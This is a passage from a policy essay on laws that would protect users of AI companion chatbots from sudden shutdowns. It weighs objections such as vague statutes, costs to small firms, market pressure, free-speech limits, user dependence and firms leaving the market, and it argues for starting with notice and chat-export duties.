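Providers already face much new law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Some of the resulting rules are vague. Justine Gluck of the same organisation told LaCasse that New York's second law leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and illegal behaviour begins. A rule about an "ending" could easily be just as vague.

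Business groups have tended to ask legislators to amend bills rather than drop them. In CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction. Small companies have the strongest complaint about cost. California's legislators accepted part of it by exempting operators with less than $500 million in revenue from child safety audits until 2032. A similar exemption from notice or export requirements would be a mistake, because small apps are the most likely to disappear and an export tool costs their operators far less than an audit.

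Market pressure works for large groups of vocal subscribers, and some critics will say that it already protects users. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days because paying customers complained, and Anthropic kept Opus 3 available without any law requiring it. But market pressure did not help Xiaojing, who was one person using a character that somebody else had written.

Constitutional law is a more serious obstacle in the United States. If a chatbot's output counts as speech, a company could argue that a duty to keep a model running forces it to keep speaking. Notice and export requirements are easier to defend. American courts are more tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain facts about its own product, and export only gives the user a copy of a conversation she has already had.

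Protecting users from sudden shutdowns could also deepen their dependence. A user who knows her companion can't vanish without warning may feel safer relying on it, and a provider might advertise the guarantee. This is a good reason not to promise permanence, but a weaker objection to sixty days' notice, which reminds everyone that the companion can end.

The best-supported objection is that heavy duties may drive companies out. When China's measures arrived, ByteDance and Alibaba closed their users' characters rather than redesign them. If every companion required a closure fund, a year of overlap and a regulator's approval to retire a model, the makers of general assistants might train their assistants to refuse affection from the start. Some people would welcome that, but users like Rae, who found comfort in a chatbot without being harmed by it, would lose a source of comfort. Legislators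 who want to avoid that result should begin with notice and export, and require a closure fund only from apps that sell companionship as their main product.
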